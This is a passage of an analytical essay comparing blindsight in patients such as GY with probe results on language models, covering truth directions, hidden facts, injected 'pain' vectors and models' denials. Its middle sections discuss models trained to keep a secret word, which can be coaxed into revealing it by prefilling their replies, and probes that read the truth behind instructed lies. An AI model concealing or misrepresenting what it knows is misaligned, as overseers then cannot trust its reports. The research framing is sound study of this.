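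This person denies seeing the light on 70% of the trials when it is there. In a two-interval forced choice, though, no criterion is needed, because the person can compare the two intervals and pick the stronger one. The difference between the two strengths has a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of √2, since both intervals are noisy. The chance that it favours the right interval is

Φ(1.12 / √2) = Φ(0.79) = 0.79

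where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The person will be right about 79% of the time. A patient with these scores would seem to have blindsight, but the example contains only one signal, and it could be a conscious one throughout.

Azzopardi and Cowey (1998), in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, measured GY's criterion and found that it was much stricter when he had to say "yes" or "no" than in forced choice. It lay about 1.87 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves, compared with 1.08 in the example. If his d′ were 1, the same formulas would give these results:

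| | Hits | False alarms | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 30% | 5% | 79% correct |
| GY's criterion, d′ of 1 | 9% | 1% | 76% correct |

With a criterion this strict, someone with moderate sensitivity would deny seeing nearly everything.

### Signs that patients see something

If patients are merely cautious, changing the question should change their answers. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth tested this with GY in 2001 by flashing bright spots across his blind field. When told to press a button if he *saw* something, he hardly ever did, but he responded to the same spots over large parts of the field when told to press it if he was *aware* of something.

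A wider choice of answers can have a similar effect. A patient called SL first had to label each trial "seen" or "guessed", and later rated her experience on a four-level scale. Her "guessed" trials turned out to include some with weak experiences and some with none. When she reported no experience, her discrimination was no better than chance.

Phillips also draws on the patients' own descriptions. GY compared a moving object to "a black shadow moving on a black background". In one experiment with faint stimuli, he suggested scoring his awareness "minus one or minus two". Complete unawareness can't sensibly have degrees, so some of what he called unawareness may have been very dim awareness. If he experiences no colours, shapes or objects in his blind field, he is understandably reluctant to call the experience vision. He has also thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood,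 and his value to researchers has depended on that blindness.

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that patients sometimes have experiences in the blind field but doubt that these experiences explain the correct guesses. The patient SL reported awareness on more than half of the trials in tasks where she performed at chance. A patient can't work out which way a line was tilted from a vague sense that something happened, and that sense could come from noticing an eye movement that the stimulus triggered.

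*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) describes a condition it calls blindsense, which supports this separation. Patients with blindsense can accurately report feeling that a stimulus is present but perform at chance in forced choice. About half of the patients in one group had it, though the concept is still controversial. If the concept holds up, a feeling of presence and the ability to discriminate can occur separately, and a patient with both may not be using the feeling to discriminate.

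### What caution leaves unexplained

If both answers depend on one signal, as in the example, a person's sensitivity in the yes/no task should predict their forced-choice score, however strict their criterion is. Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, tested GY and healthy people on both tasks. The healthy people's results matched the prediction, but GY was significantly more sensitive in forced choice than his yes/no answers implied. In the 1998 experiments, this happened only with static patterns. His results with moving patterns fitted the prediction, as expected if he had one degraded signal and a strict criterion.

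*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports the same mismatch in two monkeys with V1 removed on one side. In forced choice, one monkey looked towards the correct one of two positions on 93.8% of trials in its affected field, which is the score it would get by detecting the target on 87.6% of trials and guessing on the rest. At that detection rate, it should have looked at the target on about 87.6% of the yes/no trials that had one, but it did so on only 50.6%. Faint targets on its good side produced no such gap (66.6% predicted, 70.0% observed). A cautious criterion can't explain the gap, because both monkeys leaned towards "yes" in the affected field, one of them clearly. However, the monkeys were looking at targets to earn juice, not describing what they saw.

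An unstable criterion could explain both results. If GY's criterion moves around between trials, his yes/no answers will look noisier than the signal behind them. The measured sensitivity becomes

measured d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the criterion. With a true d′ of 1.5 and an s of 1, a yes/no test would give only 1.06, while forced choice would be unaffected. Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested this explanation, and Phillips adopts it. He proposes that GY has so little everyday use for vision on that side that he never learned where to put his criterion. Michel and Lau object that this should affect moving stimuli as well. They suggest that GY's criterion is steady for motion because he is sometimes aware of motion, and unsteady for static patterns because he has no experience to guide it.

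In a 2011 experiment, Navindra Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his answers on the blind side, so he wasn't generally more cautious there, but his bets there were a poorer guide to whether he was right.

Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, as reliably as someone who sees that it is red. If the two sides of GY's visual field look different to him, he may reasonably apply a different criterion to each.

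The two sides disagree about what a criterion is. Paying people to say "no" more often makes their criterion stricter without changing what they see. In some illusions, however, the measured criterion shifts because people's experience has changed, as when a sound makes a single flash look like two. Michel and Lau conclude that there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level of activity below which a signal produces no experience. For example, brain cells that respond to elephants occasionally fire when there is no elephant, but people don't faintly experience one each time. Michel and Lau argue that in blindsight this criterion may have become so strict that even strong signals stay below it.

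Phillips considers a second criterion unnecessary, and notes that changes in how patients respond more easily explain the effects of rewording a question. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, he argues that we should start with explanations that involve only conscious perception. Michel and Lau ask what evidence could count against this. If every shift in a criterion is a matter of reporting, two conditions with equal sensitivity can't differ in awareness, and no experiment could reveal blindsight. This objection is fair, but their own account has a similar weakness, since yes/no answers alone can't show which criterion has moved.

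### The exclusion task

Persaud and Cowey (2008), in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, tried to avoid relying on reports of awareness. They showed GY a striped pattern in either the upper or the lower part of one side of his visual field, and asked him to name the part where it did not appear. Someone who sees the pattern can do this easily, but someone whose guesses are guided by information they are unaware of may name the pattern's real location, because they don't know which location to avoid.

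On his good side, GY followed the instruction. On his blind side, he tended to name the real location, and did so more often as the contrast increased. At high contrast he chose it 62% of the time, almost the same as the 64% when his task was to find the pattern. Information about the pattern's location affected his choices, but he couldn't use it to avoid naming that location.

Phillips shows that a strict criterion for counting the pattern as seen could produce the same result. GY may have followed the rule "answer as usual, but if I see the pattern, choose the other place". If he almost never counted the pattern as seen, he would almost never reverse his answer. Phillips also finds it puzzling that someone could use unconscious information to make a slow, deliberate choice but not to reverse that choice.

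The explanation is consistent with the data, but it requires GY to have chosen a poor strategy. If one place gave him a slightly stronger impression than the other, he could have chosen the weaker one and reduced his error rate from 64% to about 36%. There is no independent evidence that he used Phillips's rule, and all of the evidence comes from one man. The experiment does show that he could use the information less flexibly than information from ordinary sight, but this doesn't establish that it was unconscious.

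### Decoding what people cannot see

Researchers can also look for information directly in the brain, without asking people to guess. The closest human counterpart of a linear probe is a classifier trained on data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels.

In 2005, John-Dylan Haynes and Geraint Rees used this method on healthy people who were looking at striped patterns with one of two orientations. Each voxel contains many cells that prefer different orientations, so it responds almost equally to both patterns. But many voxels in V1 consistently respond slightly more to one, and a linear classifier that combined their responses could identify which pattern a person was viewing. It still did better than chance when a mask made the pattern invisible and people could no longer identify its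 orientation.

This information was below even the objective threshold, and only the classifier could recover it, whereas in blindsight GY's choices show that he has the information. Separate experiments suggest that the rest of the brain sometimes uses such signals, because looking at stripes too fine to see can change how people perceive visible stripes afterwards.

In 2007, Mark Williams, Sabin Dang and Nancy Kanwisher tested whether people use the category information found in their brain activity. They asked people to sort briefly presented objects into categories, and recorded fMRI patterns on trials with right and wrong answers. They found information about the category in the early visual areas, which map the positions of things in the visual field, and in the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to object shape. The pattern for the category in the lateral occipital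 complex was stronger when people answered correctly, while in the early areas it was equally strong whether they were right or wrong.

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher concluded that the brain reads out only some of the patterns that a classifier can decode. Their evidence is correlational because they didn't alter activity in either region. The later region also gets much of its input from the early areas, so the early signal may be necessary for the task even though its strength doesn't predict correct answers.

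## Hidden knowledge, unused information or something like blindsight

Brain-imaging studies suggest that a classifier can recover information that a person doesn't use. The same may be true of probes on language models, so the table below sorts the seven groups of experiments by what they establish. Each row describes the best-studied case in its group.

| Case | Decodable | Used | Reported by default | Reportable another way | Denied |
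|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of simple statements | Yes | In part | Usually | Yes, after examples or training | Seldom |
| Facts the model never generates | Modestly | Untested | No | Probably, after reasoning | No |
| Causal direction in invented stories | Yes, within one wording | Not shown | At chance | Yes, as a choice of arrows | Under some wordings |
| Clinical hazards | Yes, partly from vocabulary | Not shown | Mostly | Untested | Unclear |
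| Truth behind a lie, or a secret word | Yes | In part | No | Yes, for secret words | Yes, by design |
| Length of a line | Yes | Yes | Only when asked | Yes | No |
| Injected "pain" vector | Yes | Yes | No | Only after training | Yes |

The evidence that the knowledge is decodable varies in strength. Truth directions carry over to new topics and, in later layers, to negated statements. The probe for ungenerated facts beat classifiers that saw only the text, but by just 14 points. The causal probe did much worse on reworded questions, and the hazard probe did almost as well at the model's first layer as at its best one. When models are instructed to lie, the main worry is that a probe tracks the requested answer instead of the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on examples in which the instruction conflicts with the truth, and it was the only probe they tested whose AUROC never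 fell below 0.900 across three models and two conditions. Probes for secret words transferred between models with different training. In two other cases the information must be present, because Claude couldn't wrap its lines correctly without some record of their length, and Ferrara put the "pain" vector into the activations himself.

**Used.** Adding a truth direction makes models label false statements as true, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites other work that made models more honest by similar steering. The entry for truth is only "in part" because a direction for likely text worked nearly as well. Nobody has reported an intervention on the facts probe. Ding and Zhang intervened only at the last layer, where copying an activation also copies its answer, and Basu and colleagues steered along a different direction from the one their probe reads. A secret word affects the hints a model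 gives. For instructed lies, Tiwari and colleagues changed 17.6% of the answers by removing 16 sparse autoencoder features that contribute strongly to the probe's score, but it isn't clear that these features carried the truth. Where a model breaks a line depends on the line's length, and the "pain" vector changed which button the models chose.

Models can often report this knowledge. Most recent models label simple statements correctly about 97% of the time, and worked examples or fine-tuning closed much of the gap between probes and outputs in older ones. For some questions, 1,000 attempts produced no correct answer, though reasoning recovers many facts that models otherwise fail to recall. Models identified causal direction when choosing between arrows but not when answering yes/no questions. Qwen flagged most of the hazards once the scoring recognised its phrasing, and nobody asked it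 about the missed ones in a different form. A model keeping a word secret often revealed it when the start of its reply was written for it. Claude gives the length of a line when asked. Qwen2.5-32B named the injected "pain" only after further training.

Models only sometimes deny the knowledge that probes recover. They often contradicted the truth probe with confidence on only one dataset. A model that gives the wrong record label has replaced the right answer without denying it. When asked for the "real" cause, Qwen usually rejected the correct direction. A triage reply without a warning is hard to classify, because the model may have missed the hazard or judged it minor. Secret-keeping models learned to refuse, while Claude never disclaims knowing a line's length. In every report, Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter answered that nothing had changed.

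### Four ways to read a gap

A probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the model's knowledge. The probe for grades of clinical evidence fits this explanation best, because a classifier given only the words of each claim beat it on every model. The early truth probes whose outputs flipped when "not" was added to a statement also fit. The hazard and causal probes fit in part, since they did well at depths where the model had barely begun to process the text. Such a probe can be detected without intervening on the model, because it will do about as well on raw words or an untrained network and tends to fail when the wording changes.

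A model may also compute information and then not use it. The clearest example is the object-counting vision model, whose answer didn't depend on the count that a probe could read from the object tokens in its last layers. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a more ambiguous case, comparing how well probes detected an emergency at the patient description and at the token where the model decides. In a Qwen model, the AUROC was about 1.00 at the description and 0.525 or 0.485 at the decision token, depending on the question format. A model with 4 billion parameters kept most of the signal at the decision token (0.871 and 0.879).

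The Qwen result looks like unused information, since the signal is near perfect where the patient is described and absent at the decision token. But the probes covered only one layer, and the information could reach that token at another layer. It could also be there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Such possibilities generally make it hard to prove that a model doesn't use information.

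Other information affects the output without appearing in any report. Line length fits this description only until someone asks for it, and secret words fit it because researchers trained the models to keep them secret. The injected "pain" vector is the strongest case. Ferrara traced it as far as the last layer, where a probe identified which vector he had added with a balanced accuracy of 99.5% in Llama and 84.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. When he added the vector at the token where the report begins, at seven different depths, the models named pain in at most 5 of 60 trials.

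The last reading is that the model can report the information but the question failed to elicit it. This covers more cases than any other reading: the small model that answered "yes" to every logic problem, the results on causal direction, many of the facts that reasoning recovers, and most of the early gaps on truth. The failure doesn't always depend on the choice of answer words. Ding and Zhang replaced "yes" and "no" with "true" and "false", and then with the Chinese equivalents, and the probe still beat the answers by at least 59.5 points.

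Even for "pain", the result depends on whether the question is about the text or the model's own state. Ferrara had an unsteered model read the steered model's answers as if someone else had written them and describe their emotional tone. At the highest steering dose, it found pain in 79% of the answers from one version of Qwen2.5-7B. That version named pain in only 2.2% of its reports about itself while steered. When Ferrara showed the models their own altered text and asked what had changed in them, they named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials across all models.

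### When the word "knowledge" is justified

The argument for calling some of these states knowledge is strongest when one piece of information explains many different outputs. A model trained to play Taboo gives varied hints that all fit one word, refuses to name it, and can often be led to say it, although it was never shown that this word was its secret. The simplest explanation is that the model worked out the word and uses it, and most people would say that a human player who did the same knew the word.

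Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts text. They consider it a mistake to infer how a system works from what it was trained to achieve. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people came to track the truth because doing so helped them have descendants.

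Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a representation that works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. They don't conclude that models have beliefs.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, starting with simple topics such as whether it is raining and leaving harder ones such as monetary policy for later. Directions for simple statements meet this requirement. The ungenerated facts are a poor test of it, because there is less reason to expect a model to know an obscure musician's record label.

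A probe's accuracy can't show whether it detects truth or a property that coincides with truth, and checking for known confounds doesn't fully solve the problem. In von Klinski and colleagues' tests on Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed all three confound checks almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.171 in another condition.

Coherence requires that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, that a paraphrase get the same verdict as the original, and that the method also work on combinations such as "A and B". Truth directions in the middle layers handle negation reasonably well, but they are less accurate on statements that take several steps to check. The causal probe fails the paraphrase test. The models that confirmed both the old and the new version of a retrained fact are also incoherent, regardless of what a probe might find in them.

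A representation is uniform if it can be read the same way across topics. A direction that meant "true" for cities and "false" for animals would not be uniform, even if it separated true from false perfectly within each topic. Truth probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence of uniformity. But when Orgad and colleagues probed models' own answers to varied tasks, they found separate signals for different skills. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently in each topic would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them all from a single representation.

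Use is the hardest requirement to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. The truth-direction experiments mostly check whether the model labels a statement "true", not whether its other judgements change accordingly. The experiment closest to the umbrella test swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude, which changed the author, greeting and currency that Claude named. But it changed what Claude represented about a passage, not a tag that marks a sentence as true.

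Simple factual statements come closest to meeting all four requirements. Recent models usually label these statements correctly when asked, so the best evidence for belief comes from cases where little knowledge is hidden.

The requirements suit secret words and line lengths less well, because neither is a claim that a model marks as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an alternative from Harding, who studied how models represent grammar. On Harding's account, a model's state represents something if the state carries information about it, the model uses the state for its task, and the state could be wrong. Claude's representation of a line's length meets all three conditions. Claude uses it to break lines and to state their length, and gave the wrong length after researchers swapped the numbers. On this account, it is fair to say that Claude knows the line's length, though "knows"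 means less here than it would for a person. The same can't be said of the grades of clinical evidence, because it is doubtful that the model's state carries information about them.

### Guessing and free report

In ordinary question answering, the closest parallel to a blindsight patient's correct guesses is a model that answers "Did c cause e?" incorrectly but picks the right arrow when given two. The parallel is loose because picking the right arrow is a correct report, and the model hasn't claimed to be only guessing.

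Phillips (2019) argues that more nuanced scales reveal conscious vision that blindsight patients' yes/no answers hide. If that is right, the arrow question corresponds to the more nuanced scale, and both the model and the patient were able to report all along.

Injected states allow a stricter comparison with blindsight. Ferrara had the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models choose between two labels, with no option to answer "nothing", which is close to the forced choice that patients face. Neither the "pain" nor the "sadness" vector shifted the models' choices towards the right label. Joy, calm and topics such as the ocean had some effect, mostly on Qwen's probabilities. When Ferrara injected the vectors at an early layer, choices did shift towards sadness, joy and the topics, but still not towards pain. So although the "pain" vector changes the models' behaviour without being reported, the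 models fail the forced-choice test that patients with blindsight pass.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's behavior is a better match for blindsight. When asked directly, the model almost never reported that a concept had been injected, yet it picked the injected concept from a list more often than chance would predict. The effect is weak, however, and the injection may simply have made the matching entry on the list stand out.

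Lederman and Mahowald's larger models, which detected injections more often than they named them, are closer to patients with blindsense.

### Use without prompting

Patients with blindsight seldom act on what is in their blind field unless an experimenter asks. In the cases where a model really uses the information, it does so without being asked. Claude breaks its lines in the right place with no mention of counting, and the "pain" vector changes choices in a task with no question about the vector.

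These models use the information spontaneously, in the sense that it affects tasks whose prompts don't request it. This is a fairer test than whether a model acts unprompted, since every output is a response to some text. Dehaene and colleagues list face perception, sentence parsing and keeping one's posture among the things people do without awareness, and line wrapping has more in common with posture than with GY's guesses.

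The importance of this difference depends on how much weight spontaneity deserves. Phillips gives it little, because people hear a computer fan or distant traffic without doing anything about it, so a conscious experience needn't lead to action. He also cites an experiment by Petra Stoerig in which patients detected stimuli just as well without a cue. If he is right, unprompted use is weak evidence of whether a state resembles conscious or unconscious perception, in a person or a model.

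### Denial and the cut-off for "yes"

*How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* describes any response in a perceptual task as the result of both the evidence and a criterion. Similarly, when a language model answers a yes/no question, the evidence is the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no", and the criterion is zero.

Suppose the margin averages 5.1 for valid arguments and 4 for invalid ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Nearly every margin is above zero, so the model almost always answers "yes" and is right on about half of a balanced test. But the two averages are 1.1 standard deviations apart, so a cut-off of 4.55, halfway between them, would make the model right 71% of the time. The small model in the logic experiments behaved much like this. GY had the opposite bias and hardly ever said "yes", but the same kind of explanation applies.

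A misplaced cut-off, the analogue of a response criterion, explains the logic results well. But it doesn't explain Llama's failure to report "pain" well, because the vector barely changed the score for that word, so no cut-off could have turned that change into a report. The causal questions fall in between. Ding and Zhang tried Platt scaling, which fits a new slope and offset to a model's scores, but the results stayed close to the original failure. This suggests that a misplaced cut-off isn't the whole explanation, although the result depends on which examples they used to fit the correction.

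Researchers have to infer patient GY's criterion from his hits and false alarms, but they can read a model's margin on every trial. They may also be able to see where in the network a criterion operates. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the logit lens showed the probability of "yes" coming close to 100% a few layers before the end, then collapsing. Suppression that late looks more like a response criterion than the perceptual criterion Michel and Lau propose. This comparison is speculative because nobody knows what would count as a perceptual criterion in a model.

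The blindsight patient GY reported awareness far more often on his good side than on his blind side, so his reports carried information about his vision. Qwen2.5-32B gave the same answer whether or not anyone had altered its activations, so its answer, unlike GY's denials of awareness, is not evidence about its state in either direction.

### Where the comparison is weakest

A probe reads a model's activations from outside, whereas in blindsight the patient makes the guess. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to someone who infers a belief from a brain scan. The human counterpart of a probe's success is therefore the classifier that read the orientation of stripes from people's visual cortex when they couldn't identify it themselves, and that result isn't called blindsight.

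The best reply to this objection is that a linear probe only takes a weighted sum of activations, and later layers do the same, so the rest of the network could read anything the probe can. But the birth-year experiments showed that a network may rely on very different directions from the ones a probe finds. The reply therefore shows that the information is available to the model, but not whether the model uses it. Only experiments in which the model itself chooses an answer avoid the objection.

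Identifying blindsight also requires a contrast with ordinary sight. Researchers know what GY lacks in his right visual field because he has it in his left. A language model has no equivalent of the intact field, and researchers don't agree on what would count as one.

The J-space may be a counterpart to the brain's shared workspace, since Dehaene and colleagues see close parallels between the two. Information that affects Claude's output from outside the J-space would then correspond to unconscious vision. But Gurnee and colleagues defined the J-space by its effect on a model's words, so it is unsurprising that a model fails to put into words what lies outside it. The dissociation in blindsight, by contrast, was a discovery. The parallel also covers only access consciousness, while most of the argument about blindsight concerns experience.

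Comparing two states within one model may be a better substitute for a blindsight patient's sighted side. In Llama, the "ocean" vector made the matching report much more probable, but the "pain" vector didn't. A fair comparison would match the two states on how well the model can discriminate each one, as Navindra Persaud and colleagues did for the two halves of GY's visual field.

A model's denials may come from training. Developers often train assistants to disclaim feelings, and Ferrara cites work by Macar and colleagues, who traced the detection of injected concepts to a circuit that answers "no" by default unless evidence of an injection suppresses that answer. This default emerges when developers train a model on people's preferences between responses. Such a trained response criterion is a reason to put little weight on a model's denial.

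The denial may still be correct, and removing it doesn't necessarily uncover anything. With one wording, an adapter trained to remove the denial of feelings made Qwen2.5-7B report "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, including those with no injection, and never made it name pain. Blindsight patients aren't free of such influences either. GY, for example, has thought of himself as blind on one side since childhood.

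The two cases differ more sharply in their response to training. Michel and Lau note that GY still couldn't tell which of his guesses were right after years of experiments, which suggests a fixed limit. Ferrara's models, by contrast, learned to report the injected vectors perfectly from 80 tasks. Either the models had only lacked practice, or the training built a new route to the output. The adapter's failure on most new vectors favours the second explanation.

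### Introspective blindsight

Most of the model cases concern the world, such as whether a statement is true, who recorded an album or what a story implies. Injected vectors concern the model's own state, so they call for a different comparison. A hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight" could reliably guess the answers to questions about their own mental states without any inner sense of them. If they were anxious and someone asked whether they were, they would guess "yes" without feeling anything either way.

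It is unclear whether that ability would count as introspection. It would provide good information about the person's mind, but without the experience that normally accompanies introspection. The untrained models that fail to name an injected state lack even this ability. A model trained to report its states would come closer to it if it could also name states that weren't in its training. Its reports would then be useful evidence about its activations, but they would leave open whether it experiences anything.

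### An experiment that would separate the readings

A method from blindsight research could distinguish most of these possibilities. Researchers would inject a concept vector while a model reads one of two identically worded passages. In one task, the model would see a single passage and say whether anything changed while it was reading, and the researchers would record the yes/no margin. In the other, it would see both passages and say which one was affected. The researchers would also measure a behaviour that the vector should influence, then ablate the probe's direction and repeat the experiment.

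The two tasks are directly comparable because an AUROC and a forced choice both compare an altered case with an unaltered one. If both answers come from the same signal, the AUROC of the margin should match the share of correct forced choices. For example, an AUROC of 0.79 should correspond to 79% correct, regardless of the cut-off for "yes".

| Reading | Probe against controls | Ablating its direction | Forced choice | Yes/no margin |
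|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe learned the task | No better | No effect | Any result | Any result |
| Information unused | Better | No effect | Chance | Chance |
| Used, not reported | Better | Changes behaviour | Chance | Chance |
| Reportable, question failed | Better | Changes reports | Above chance | Matches forced choice |
| Like blindsight | Better | Changes the guesses | Above chance | Well below forced choice |

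The last row shows the pattern that Azzopardi and Cowey found in GY with static images. An unstable criterion might explain that pattern. The same artefact could appear in a model if researchers pooled margins from differently worded questions, because each wording shifts the margin by a different amount. They would need to compute the AUROC separately for each wording, and use enough wordings that the result doesn't depend on any single one.

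Ding and Zhang have released the yes/no probabilities for every item in their main test, so some of this can be checked without a new experiment. An AUROC close to the 98.8% that the 7-billion-parameter model achieved in the choice between arrows would mean that the yes/no output contained the answer but the cut-off was misplaced. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that asking a yes/no question kept the answer out of the output. Causal direction would then be a better candidate for the last row of the table than anything tested so far.
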